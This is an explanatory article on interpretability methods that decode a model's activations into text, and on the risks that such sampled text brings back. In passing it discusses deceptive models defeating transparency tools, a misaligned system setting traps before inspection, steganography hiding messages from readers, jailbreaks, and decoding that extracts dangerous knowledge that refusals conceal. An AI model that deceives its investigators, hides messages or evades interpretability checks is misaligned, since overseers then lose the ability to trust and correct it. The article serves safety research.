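# Self-decoding interpretability and the text channel in the study of dangerous AI models

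## What internals-only study is and which risks it removes

Internals-only study means examining an AI model through its weights and activations, without sampling any text from it. The idea applies mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers usually find out whether a model is dangerous by questioning it, but a dangerous model's answers may themselves do harm. They may contain instructions for a weapon, mislead the person who reads them, or carry something harmful into another system that processes them later. Studying only the internals lets researchers learn about the model without generating those answers.

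However, the internals are numbers, which people find hard to read. Since 2024, several groups have published methods that turn activations into sentences by having the studied model, or a copy of it, describe them. Internals-only study was appealing because it avoided sampled text, and this self-decoding brings sampled text back. How much of the original danger returns depends on what the text can convey and which model's weights produce it, and both of these depend on where in a language model text comes from.

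### From text to activations and back to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this computation in the transformer, the dominant design for language models. The model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings information from other positions in the text to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately and often retrieves facts as it does so.

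Both components add their results to the vector that reaches them. If h(ℓ) is the activation at one position after layer ℓ, and A(ℓ) and M(ℓ) are the amounts that attention and the MLP contribute there, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ).

Applying the formula to every layer in turn shows that an activation is the token's initial vector plus everything the components up to that layer have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For the input "The capital of France is", the vector at the last position starts as a generic entry for the word "is", and some layers later it also holds information about France, capitals and what probably comes next.

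After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. At this point the model has not written any text. To produce text, a small program outside the network samples one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating this for each token in the reply.

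An investigator can read a model's weights without running it, run it on text that people supply, or sample from it. Running the model produces activations at every layer and position and probabilities for the next token, but no token has to be chosen. Sampling chooses a token and adds it to the text, so the model's own continuation becomes part of its input. Running a model can easily turn into sampling, because an investigator who repeatedly looks up the most probable next token and types it in is sampling by hand.

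Much useful work is internals-only. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, researchers trained a model further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which made it misbehave far more broadly. They ran the original and altered models on the same prompts and compared their average activations. The internal features behind the change included ones for villain personas and gaslighting. This comparison needs only prompts that people supply. The researchers also studied the features' causal effects. For some of those checks, measuring a shift in next-token probabilities would be enough, though it is tempting to sample text.

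### Probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

Three tools recur in this kind of work. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is false. The usual linear version multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that someone can recover the property from the activation, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses the property. A flexible probe may learn the task from irrelevant patterns, so careful researchers also test their probes on random labels and compare the results.

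Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for properties that nobody has named in advance. Its encoder maps an activation h to a much longer list z of feature strengths, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing, and researchers or an automated pipeline can name it from the inputs that activate it most strongly. But many of the features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

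The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the model stopped there, and produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For example, when a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first at the last layer. Rankings from early layers can be unreliable because those layers may hold information in a format that the matrix does not fit. The logit lens displays words, but nobody samples from the ranking or feeds text back into the model.

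### Microscope AI

The best-known argument for learning from a model without using its output comes from Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and warned that the post was his interpretation of Olah. Olah commented that it was pretty accurate and credited his colleague Nick Cammarata with the term "microscope AI" for this approach.

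Most plans for advanced AI assume agents, systems that take actions in the world. Under microscope AI, people would instead train a model to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and use those findings to guide their own actions. The post gives the example of Google Translate, which people could study for the linguistic knowledge it has implicitly acquired instead of using it to translate. Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents and put more weight on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. Hubinger thought a coalition with very good tools and a strong lead might still manage with microscopes for quite some time.

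Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the vision into a two-step procedure. First, people train a predictive model while using transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimisation, which roughly means that it does not search for whatever would best achieve some goal. If they find any, they halt. Second, they use the tools to understand what the model has learned about the data. Hubinger was unsure that the check could work. A good world model should be able to work out the best action for an agent in a given situation, and doing so probably takes optimisation, so modelling the world and optimising may not be clearly separable. A model might also start to optimise, and to deceive, before the tools could detect it.

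Evidence that anyone can extract new knowledge this way was thin at first. Daniel Filan, reviewing the 2019 post about a year later, observed that go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong go programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from their internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites stronger evidence from 2023, when researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. According to the same paper, most scientists still cannot do this because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself. A tool that described a model's contents in plain sentences would lower that barrier, which probably explains much of self-decoding's appeal.

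Microscope AI is a plan for learning about the world by studying a model, whereas someone who studies a dangerous model mostly wants to learn about the model itself. The tools are the same, but the starting point is worse because Hubinger's procedure stops when the model turns out to be optimising, and a model that people already suspect of being dangerous may well fail that check right away.

### The argument from consequences

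A microscope takes no actions, which is an obvious gain in safety. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued in a comment under Hubinger's post that the important feature is that the system does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs. Manipulating or deceiving someone means choosing an output for its effect on that person, which a system cannot do if it never predicts the effects of its outputs. No agent can meet this condition. A robot, for example, cannot vacuum a floor without predicting what its motor commands will do. A system that answers questions might or might not meet it. Byrnes thought the only way to ensure that a system did was to keep the user interface out of the training objective, by training the world model first and having people build the means of reading it separately. Interpretability tools seemed to him about as good an interface as any.

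The commenter Gurkenglas contrasted oracles, which need some incentive to give useful answers, with microscopes, which "cannot help but understand". Ofer replied that a microscope needs training too, and that a model learning to predict the next word has an incentive to answer the question of what that word is. Ofer thought the difference lay in how people use the model after training, and that a microscope is only as safe as its training procedure. Byrnes also regarded safe training as an open question. He imagined running the training on an encrypted computer in an underground bunker, then cutting the power before inspecting the result, but conceded that an ambitious misaligned system could still have left traps on the hard drive.

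Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, defined the condition more precisely. Processing stays "within-universe" if no step of the algorithm becomes more likely because of its anticipated effects on the outside world. Byrnes argued that training on existing data does not push a model away from this, because a slight tendency to consider outside effects would not improve its predictions. People can change that by reading the model carelessly. Suppose they watch its predictions of share prices during training and buy whenever it keeps predicting a rise. Their purchases push the price up, so predictions of a rise come true more often than predictions of a fall, and the model drifts towards self-fulfilling prophecy. One remedy is to end training permanently before anyone looks inside the model.

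A commenter objected that deception might appear without any such reason, just because the simplest model that did well in training was deceptive. Byrnes answered that, for pure prediction, a model that couldn't plan in the real world should be simpler still. He was not certain, because a model that can model the world might automatically be able to plan, and the commenter thought it would.

The dispute matters less here because many of the models that people now worry about fail Byrnes's condition. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, and deploy them as agents, so nothing ensures that the likely effects of a model's text play no part in what it writes. The argument about the interface still holds. Training has shaped the model's text for its effect on graders and users, but has not shaped its activations for their effect on a probe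 built later. This is true only while the tools are kept out of training. In a passage that Hubinger quotes, Olah and his coauthors warned that a model which people optimise to look right in an interpretability interface may end up fooling them. Hubinger also doubted that transparency tools would work against a deceptive model that was actively trying to defeat them.

### Three risks of the text channel

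Byrnes's argument is about manipulation and deceit. Sampled text can also do harm without manipulating or deceiving anyone, and a safeguard against one kind of harm may do nothing about another.

A model can release hazardous knowledge without any bad intent. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether it came from a model with hostile goals or an obliging assistant. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that it is very difficult to keep models from knowing dangerous information or from divulging it. Developers can add filters, but there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks (tricks that get past such safeguards), and developers can discover each one only by trial. Some models lack these safeguards by design. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful requests and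 which laboratories keep for internal use to measure dangerous capabilities.

Internals-only study reduces this risk by limiting how much information reaches the investigator. A yes-or-no probe yields at most one bit for each activation. A passage of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 100 × log₂(100,000) bits, or about 1,660, which is enough for a paragraph of instructions. With a good probe, an investigator might find evidence that a model has some piece of knowledge without seeing the knowledge itself. But this protection depends on the tool's limited output. The internals contain everything the model knows, and interpretability tools are designed to extract that knowledge, so the protection weakens as the tools improve.

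Text chosen to influence its reader can do harm even if it is false or contains no dangerous information. For example, an investigator might read a well-judged reassurance and approve the model for release. This kind of influence requires some understanding of how people react. Hubinger discusses a proposal called STEM AI, in which a system would learn only from problems in science, engineering and mathematics, partly because a model that knows nothing about human behaviour is much less able to trick anyone. A model trained on humanity's written record is at the other extreme. Withholding its text from investigators prevents it from using the medium in which it is most capable. They can still draw false conclusions from a misleading probe, but the model can't use written arguments to persuade them.

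Text can carry information that human readers miss. In steganography, a model deliberately encodes information in text that reads normally, and a later copy or another system picks it up. Unwanted traits can also spread through text unintentionally. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with Evans, explains that when developers train one model on text from another, such traits may survive in subtle patterns even after the developers remove the visibly bad outputs. The traits can stay dormant until something triggers them, or appear in one student model and not in another. A human finding nothing wrong with a text is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to store or train on. Probe scores could also end up in training data, but they are short and in a format people chose, so they leave much less room for unintended patterns.

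### What a "no text" rule would forbid

A laboratory that wanted these protections would need a written rule, but "no text" becomes ambiguous once copies of the model exist. No published protocol seems to resolve this ambiguity. Olah and Hubinger described a way of using models but did not specify which sampling runs it would exclude. The strict, middle and loose readings below are working distinctions, not terms from the literature.

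The strict reading bars any sampling from the studied model, including from copies that have been trained further. It is the natural choice for anyone concerned mainly with hazardous knowledge, because a copy trained on a new task probably retains most of what the original knew and can presumably still put it into words. The strict reading still allows investigators to pass activations to a model with entirely different weights.

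Under the middle reading, nobody may sample from the unmodified model, but sampling from trained copies is acceptable. The argument for this is that training can replace the dispositions that made the original's text untrustworthy, so a copy that has learned to report accurately on activations no longer writes as the original would. But a copy trained for only ten more steps also satisfies the rule, and it will write almost exactly what the original writes. The rule would need a standard for how much training is enough, and there is no obvious one.

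The loose reading bars only native output, the text that the model writes in reply to a prompt in ordinary use. It allows the unmodified model to write about its own activations when a researcher inserts them into a separate run. One possible defence is that a dangerous model does harm in response to a situation, such as a user's request or an opportunity to act, and a run in which it only describes a vector presents no such situation. This defence addresses influence and perhaps deliberate steganography, but it hardly addresses hazardous knowledge, which is harmful whatever prompted the model to write it down.

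Probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens satisfy all three readings, but the readings disagree about self-decoding. This matters in practice because researchers who train a model to explain activations typically start from a copy of the studied model. Barez and colleagues report that this usually works better than starting from another model, but the strict reading rules it out. Byrnes's condition also counts against using a copy. He wanted an interface that people build separately from the training objective, and every method that samples from the studied model's weights, whether in the original or a trained copy, reuses the machinery that training built for writing text.

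## Patchscopes and SelfIE: prompting a model with its own activations

The easiest verbaliser to obtain is the studied model itself, with its weights unchanged. Two papers introduced this approach at about the same time. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework for feeding a model's activations back into it, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) develops one procedure in detail. (SelfIE is short for self-interpretation of embeddings, where "embedding" means an activation.) Both methods take an activation from one run of a model and insert it into another run, with a prompt designed to make the model put it into words. Neither needs any training, because both rely on language models' existing ability to repeat, complete or summarise their input.

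### The steps of a Patchscope

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model's activation for "United States" holds. The researcher first runs the studied model on a source prompt, such as a sentence from Wikipedia that mentions the country, and saves the activation h at layer ℓ and position i, here the position of the word "States". This is the source pass. The researcher may then transform the saved vector with a function f, though often f leaves it as it is. Next comes a second prompt, the target prompt, which contains a placeholder: "The largest city in x", for example. The model starts on this prompt in a separate verbalising pass, and when the computation reaches a chosen layer ℓ*, the researcher overwrites the activation at the placeholder's position i*:

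h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ)).

The bar marks an activation from the verbalising pass. The remaining layers run as usual, but on the inserted vector instead of the one for "x". If the model continues with "is New York City", the country evidently came from the inserted vector.

Researchers had already used this kind of replacement, called patching, to find out which activations matter for an answer. They swap one activation and see whether the answer changes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to get a description of the activation.

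Setting up a Patchscope requires five choices, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues write as (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*). T is the target prompt, which largely determines the kind of information that comes out. "The largest city in x" elicits a city, while "Tell me facts about x" leaves the answer open. i* is the position in the target prompt where the activation is replaced. The mapping f converts the studied model's vectors into a form the verbalising pass can use, and it can be the identity (no change) when both passes use the same model. M* is the verbaliser, which they call the target model. It can differ from the studied model, but in most of their experiments the two are the same. The replacement happens at the target layer ℓ*, which need not be the layer the vector came from.

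After the replacement, the verbalising pass can access the source prompt only through the inserted vector. Nothing else in the run mentions the United States, so a correct answer means that the vector carried something identifying the country. The vector need not have contained the words "New York City", however. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state explicitly that the layers after the replacement can add information of their own, and that a Patchscope shows only what those layers can get out of an activation.

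### From a readout to free text

The logit lens is a Patchscope in which f is the identity and ℓ* is the model's last layer. Only the unembedding step remains after that layer, so the target prompt has no effect. The tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, uses the same target layer but first applies a matrix and a constant that researchers fitted in advance. Neither lens requires sampling.

A more capable readout passes the vector through some of the model's layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote target prompts of the form "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaced the activation at the question mark with the vector, at the same layer it came from. The pattern makes the model more likely to repeat whatever token the vector stands for. They used this "token identity" Patchscope to test how early in the computation one can read off the model's final prediction. On 2,000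 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, they counted how often the Patchscope's top-ranked token matched the model's top-ranked token after its last layer.

In all four models tested, which had 6 to 13 billion parameters, the token identity prompt beat both lenses from layer 10 upwards, by as much as 98% in layers 18 to 22. Every method did badly in the first ten layers. The prompt probably did better because the model's own later layers are better than a single matrix at converting a mid-layer vector into a prediction. The experiment still needs only one set of next-token probabilities per activation, so it is no worse than the logit lens for the text channel.

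Researchers can sample text from the model when the answer may take several words. In their attribute experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations for subjects such as countries, companies and fruits from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and inserted them into prompts like "The largest city in x". The model then wrote up to 20 tokens. The researchers compared these continuations with linear probes trained to predict the same attributes, averaging over source layers. The Patchscope did significantly better on six of twelve tasks, significantly worse on one and about the same on the other five. Some of the gaps were large. The Patchscope correctly identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and the country a food comes from 63.8% of the time, compared with 5.1%.

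The comparison favours the Patchscope. A Patchscope counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the 20 tokens for at least one choice of target layer, whereas the probe made a single prediction. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, very few for training a probe. The researchers also kept only the cases where GPT-J gave the right answer when they asked it in words, so the model's weights already held every fact in the test.

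That last condition probably explains much of the result. A probe has to find the chief executive's name in the activation for the company, whereas a Patchscope only has to identify the company, because the model can recall the name during the verbalising pass. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution in their appendix that a successful extraction does not show that the activation explicitly encodes the attribute. An investigator using a Patchscope to learn what a dangerous model was representing at some moment would therefore get an answer that mixes the activation's contents with the model's other knowledge of the subject.

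### "Alexander the Great", layer by layer

Free text is most useful when nobody can list the possible answers in advance. To study how a model identifies who a name refers to, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt made of short descriptions: "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", then an entry for Samsung, and then "x". They ran the model on a name and, for each early layer, took the activation at the name's last token and inserted it at "x" in the same layer. For "Alexander the Great", the last token is "Great", and Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, continued the prompt as follows.

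| Layer | What the model wrote after the inserted activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Britain: Country in the European Union" |
| 2 | "Wall Street Crash of 1929: Financial crisis in the United States" |
| 3 | "Wall Street Bubble: The Great Depression" |
| 4 | "Wall Street: Wall Street in New York City" |
| 5 | "Ancient Greek ruler, and the first to rule all of the then known world" |

At layer 1, the vector represents little more than the word "Great", which the model completes in the most common way. In layers 2 to 4, according to the researchers' annotation, it covers "the Great", which leads the model to the Great Depression. By layer 5, attention has brought in "Alexander", and the model's description fits Alexander the Great. Someone designing a probe for this name would be unlikely to include the Great Depression as an option.

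The example also shows how much the text depends on the model that writes it. The link from "Wall Street Crash" to "the Great" is a person's interpretation, and someone who saw only the layer 2 output would conclude that the model was processing something about finance. The layer 5 output includes a false claim about ruling the known world, which presumably comes from what the model associates with Alexander. The layer 5 activation needn't contain that claim.

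In a larger test with 400 names and a different model family, Vicuna, the descriptions grew more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly became less similar. The researchers suspect a flaw in the procedure, which they call placeholder contamination. Replacing the activation at layer 7 leaves the placeholder's activations in layers 1 to 6 unchanged, and the tokens the model then writes can attend to them. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B first described a type of pasta, then the hotel company, then the socialite, and from layer 7 onwards it wrote things like "Placeholder for a variable or concept". A reader can spot that mistake, but could take the layer 7 output for "Dwayne Johnson", which was "Abbreviation for the United States", as a real finding.

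### Getting an answer the model did not give

Because the verbalising pass can compute, researchers can also use it to improve a model's reasoning. A model may correctly answer who created Visual Basic Script and who runs Microsoft, but still fail when asked for "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues built 1,104 two-step queries of this kind and kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately.

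Their Patchscope splits the query. The source pass covers "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and the researchers take the activation at its last token, by which point the model has probably identified Microsoft. They insert it at the end of "The current CEO of" and let the model continue for up to 20 tokens. This gave the right answer for 50% of the queries, against 19.57% for ordinary generation. Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.71%. (That is not a whole number of queries out of 46, so the step-by-step baseline may cover a slightly different set.)

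The sample is small, and a query counted as solved if any combination of source and target layers worked, which gave the Patchscope many more attempts than ordinary generation. The researchers also knew where to split each query because they had constructed the queries themselves. They present the result as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found a better way of answering questions.

The source prompt did not include the words "The current CEO of", so the activation cannot contain an answer to that question as such. It contained something that pointed to Microsoft, and the verbalising pass went from Microsoft to its CEO. For some of these queries, the model wrote a correct answer that it had failed to give in ordinary use. With self-decoding, the text channel can therefore carry more than what a model was already representing or would have written anyway.

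### SelfIE: asking for a summary

People can give a chat model a passage and ask for a summary. SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, replaces the passage with an activation. In the default setup, the user's message consists of five placeholder tokens, and the model's reply already begins with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The researchers overwrite all five placeholders with the same activation at layer 3. The model then continues the reply with a description, one token at a time, and the researchers insert the activation again for each new token. In Patchscopes terms, the target prompt is a request for a summary, f is the identity and ℓ* is 3.

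The activation may come from a much later layer than layer 3. Chen and colleagues suggest that different layers represent information in a roughly common format because they all add to the same residual stream. Their tests give this some support. Inserting the activation before layer 20 generally worked better than inserting it later, perhaps because later insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the position where the model writes.

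They mostly used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. When they gave it a physics question involving syrup, the descriptions moved from "glittery" in early layers to thickness and then to viscosity, the concept the question was about. Other examples covered moral dilemmas, made-up people and harmful requests, where SelfIE brought out dangerous knowledge that the model's refusals normally conceal. They also decoded activations from 100 scenarios in which the model chose to deceive someone, and reported an orderly progression of themes from lower to higher layers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for each of seven themes they selected the 100 descriptions that matched it most closely, so every theme was bound to appear somewhere.

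### The relevancy score

A language model that has begun a sentence tends to carry on. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation might contain all of that, or it might contain only Mount Everest, with the rest following from the words already on the page. To tell these apart, they compute a relevancy score for each token tᵢ of the description:

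score(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | I, t₁…tᵢ₋₁, h) − P(tᵢ | I, t₁…tᵢ₋₁).

Here, I is the prompt that asks for the summary, t₁…tᵢ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, and h is the inserted activation. The first probability comes from a run with the activation inserted, and the second from a run with the placeholders left unchanged. Suppose the model gives "Everest" a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.05 without it. The score is 0.65, so the activation is responsible for most of that word's probability. If "attraction" gets 0.92 with the activation and 0.90 without it, the score is 0.02, so the word's probability comes mostly from the prompt and the tokens already written.

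The score takes little compute and catches an obvious source of error, but both low and high scores can mislead. Even if the activation did contain the idea of tourism, "tourist" could get a low score, because "Mount Everest is a popular" might already make the word so likely that the activation could hardly raise its probability further. A high score shows that the activation caused the word, but not that the word describes the activation correctly.

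### Testing SelfIE against a known answer

For a test with known answers, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. A typical sample describes a bedroom with a closed wooden door leading east, followed by a few of the player's actions. The model reads this in the source pass, and the researchers take the activation at the last mention of the door. In the verbalising pass, they ask the model whether the door is now "open" or "closed", and allow only those two answers. This prompt names the door but leaves out the story. The researchers built the data so that neither the object nor the story alone would reveal the answer.

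Over 3,400 samples, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat recovered the right state in 60 to 80% of cases, about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples, and did better with activations from later layers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions are faithful to the activations. It is some evidence, since the verbalising pass could get the information only from the activations, but guessing between two states would be right half the time.

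SelfIE and the probe performed equally well, which also counts against using SelfIE when the question is known in advance. A hundred labelled examples are not hard to collect, and a probe gives its answer without producing text. SelfIE lets researchers ask about things that nobody has labelled, but the TextWorld test does not measure how well it does that, because the test has only two fixed options.

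The versions of LLaMA-2-Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters were less accurate than the 70B version. They also ignored the instruction to pick one of the two states more often, in 27.17% of the 7B model's replies and 17.68% of the 13B model's, compared with 3.84% for the 70B model. After the researchers discarded those replies, all three models were about equally accurate. The smaller models' activations apparently held the information just as well, but the models were worse at following the prompt. If this holds more generally, more capable models will be better at describing their own activations, and those are also the models whose text investigators have most reason to avoid.

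### Why later methods added training

Barez and colleagues consider the main limitation of Patchscopes to be that it uses an unmodified model, which was not trained to interpret activations. Moving an activation from one context to another can put the model in a state unlike any it was in during training, and the model may then distort or lose some of the information in the activation. These errors are hard to notice because the model still writes fluent sentences.

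Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, show how fragile the results can be. They took a sparse autoencoder vector that responds to event-handling code and asked Llama-3.3-70B what it meant, changing only the vector's length. At one length the model described a small hill or mound of earth, at double that length a notification or alarm, and at triple a formal meeting. They admit to picking a striking example, but the average results are also poor. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to describe a vector's topic, the right Wikipedia topic was the closest match to its description only about 1% of the time. In a related test on models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the right topic was among the 100 closest matches less than 2% of the time at every size. Size is evidently not enough when a model has to name a topic itself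 instead of choosing between two options.

Pepper and colleagues address this by replacing f with a small adapter, a learned transformation, while keeping the language model frozen. The simplest adapter multiplies the vector by one number and adds a learned constant vector, so it has 4,097 parameters for the 8-billion-parameter model. The best adapter raised topic accuracy to about 94%. They also tried two-step questions such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They decoded activations at every layer and position, ten times each. At least one description named the unstated intermediate step for 56.4% of 500 questions without an adapter and 91.0% with one.

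The untrained figure overstates how useful the method is. For questions on which both versions succeeded, only 0.38% of the untrained descriptions named the intermediate step, or roughly one in 260. The researchers could find it because they knew what to look for, but an investigator who didn't would have to pick it out from hundreds of other fluent descriptions. The adapter raised the share to 4.26%, still only about one in 23.

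The insertion point may partly explain why the 2024 results were better. Pepper and colleagues insert the vector before the first layer, as if it were an ordinary word, while many of the Patchscopes experiments insert it at the layer it came from, which normally processes vectors in that format. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also inserted activations as if they were words, and found that a copy of the studied model wrote nonsense without further training. Even when the output is sensible, the model's learned associations can override the vector. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) inserted an activation for a purple broccoli, and the model called it green. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) accordingly treats the text from both methods as something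 to check against the source activation before anyone relies on it.

Most successors train the verbaliser. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of training tasks and used Patchscopes as the untrained baseline. Natural language autoencoders followed in 2026. Patchscopes and SelfIE are now mainly points of comparison, but all of these methods still insert an activation into a prompt and sample text about it.

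### Which "no text" rules they break

Some uses of these methods involve no sampled text. The token identity Patchscope ends with a set of probabilities, as the logit lens does, so it satisfies even the strict reading. The TextWorld test could also satisfy it if researchers compared the probabilities of "open" and "closed" without sampling either word.

When the studied model writes a description of its own activation, it violates both the strict and middle readings. The middle reading makes an allowance for trained copies, but Patchscopes and SelfIE use the original weights. By this standard they are worse than later methods that train a copy, even though they seem to intervene less. An adapter like Pepper and colleagues' makes little difference, because the unmodified model still writes every word.

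The loose reading allows a SelfIE summary or a description of "Alexander the Great". It is less clear about prompts such as "The current CEO of", where the researcher supplies the subject as a vector and the model answers a question, which is close to ordinary use. The loose reading assumes that the verbalising pass presents no harmful request, but the target prompt can contain one, and the vector may encode one. If an investigator takes an activation from a request for dangerous instructions and inserts it into a prompt that asks for details, the model may in effect be answering the original request.

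## LatentQA and activation oracles: training a copy to answer questions

Pan and colleagues also blame the brittleness of Patchscopes and SelfIE on the mismatch between an inserted activation and what the model normally processes at that point. To fix this, they train the verbaliser on activations paired with true statements about them. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA, and their training method Latent Interpretation Tuning.

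The hard part is finding true statements to train on, because nobody can look at an activation and write down what it represents. Pan and colleagues therefore give the studied model an instruction, which its activations ought to reflect, and then collect questions that the instruction answers.

### Latent Interpretation Tuning

Each training example starts with a control prompt that gives the model a persona, a goal or some information, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The prompt is followed by a stimulus, which is an ordinary message such as a question about the colour of the sky, and in some examples by a reply in character. Pan and colleagues wrote some starting ideas by hand, then had OpenAI's o1-preview expand them into dialogues and write question-answer pairs about the assistant's behaviour. For the pirate prompt, the question might be how the assistant will speak, and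 the answer would be "like a pirate". The dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 8,703 are about information in the prompt, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

The researchers run the studied model on this text and save its activations at layer 15. For many examples they keep only the activations at the stimulus. If they also kept those at the control prompt, the verbaliser could do well just by reading the word "pirate" off the activation at that word. The stimulus never mentions pirates, but its activations still contain some information from the control prompt, carried forward by attention.

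The verbaliser, which Pan and colleagues call the decoder, starts as a copy of the studied model. Its input is a row of dummy tokens followed by a question q. The researchers overwrite the dummy tokens' activations at layer 0 with the saved ones, written [Act] below, and train the copy to minimise

L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | [Act], q, a₁…aₜ₋₁),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. The loss falls as the copy gives that answer a higher probability. This step involves no sampling, because the answer is already there. Sampling begins when someone puts a new activation and a new question to the finished decoder.

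Training freezes the copy's original weights and adds low-rank adapters (LoRA) to them. Ignoring a constant, an adapter turns a weight matrix W into W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 32, as here, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Most of the decoder's weights are therefore the same as the studied model's.

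Training seems to deal with the mismatch. Pan and colleagues compared 25 combinations of source layer and insertion layer, and moving activations from layer 15 to layer 0 gave the lowest test loss. Early insertion had also worked better for SelfIE.

### Recovering personas and facts

In the main reading test, Pan and colleagues used a hidden system prompt (instructions that a developer places before a conversation) to tell Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be one of 25 famous people or characters. A harder version used 25 scientists, who are more difficult to tell apart. The decoder received activations only from the user's messages, which came from an existing instruction dataset, and none from text the studied model had written. GPT-4 then used the decoder's answers to pick a persona from the list.

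The decoder identified the persona in 100% of the easy cases and 92% of the hard ones. SelfIE scored more than 75 percentage points lower on both. GPT-4, which read the whole conversation, including the studied model's replies, scored 2.7 points lower than the decoder on the easy cases and 18.7 points lower on the hard ones. With a 1-billion-parameter model and decoder, accuracy fell to 30% on the easy cases and 12% on the hard ones.

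So the activations at the user's messages carried the persona, and the decoder could describe it in words. But the persona was written in the system prompt, where an investigator with access to the input could have read it. When a model acquires a dangerous disposition in training, the input need not contain any text describing it.

A second test repeated the attribute experiment from Patchscopes, with activations from Wikipedia text that mentions a country, an athlete or some other subject. The decoder beat Patchscopes by 38.2 points on average over six kinds of fact. For a country's currency, it was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for Patchscopes. It also beat linear probes on five of the six. However, Pan and colleagues took the probe figures from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, whose probes read GPT-J, an older model, so the two methods weren't tested on the same model. As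 with Patchscopes, a decoder that identifies the country from the activations can supply the currency from its own training.

The decoder can also provide training signals that steer the studied model, and Pan and colleagues used it this way to elicit harmful capabilities.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues kept the basic design but wanted a verbaliser that could handle questions very unlike those in its training. The prompt for their activation oracle names the layer that the activations came from, then has one placeholder token (a question mark) for each activation, then the question. For a film review, it might give layer 18, three placeholders and a question about whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the activation hᵢ at each placeholder becomes

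hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖,

where vᵢ is the saved activation and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 300, the formula shrinks vᵢ to length 10, keeps its direction and adds it to hᵢ. Vectors from any layer, and even differences between two activations, thus arrive at the same strength. This removes the sensitivity to length that Pepper and colleagues found in an untrained model, though the oracle can no longer tell how long the original vector was. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because overwriting, as Pan and colleagues do, made activations at the placeholders grow about 100,000-fold during training when they inserted at this layer.

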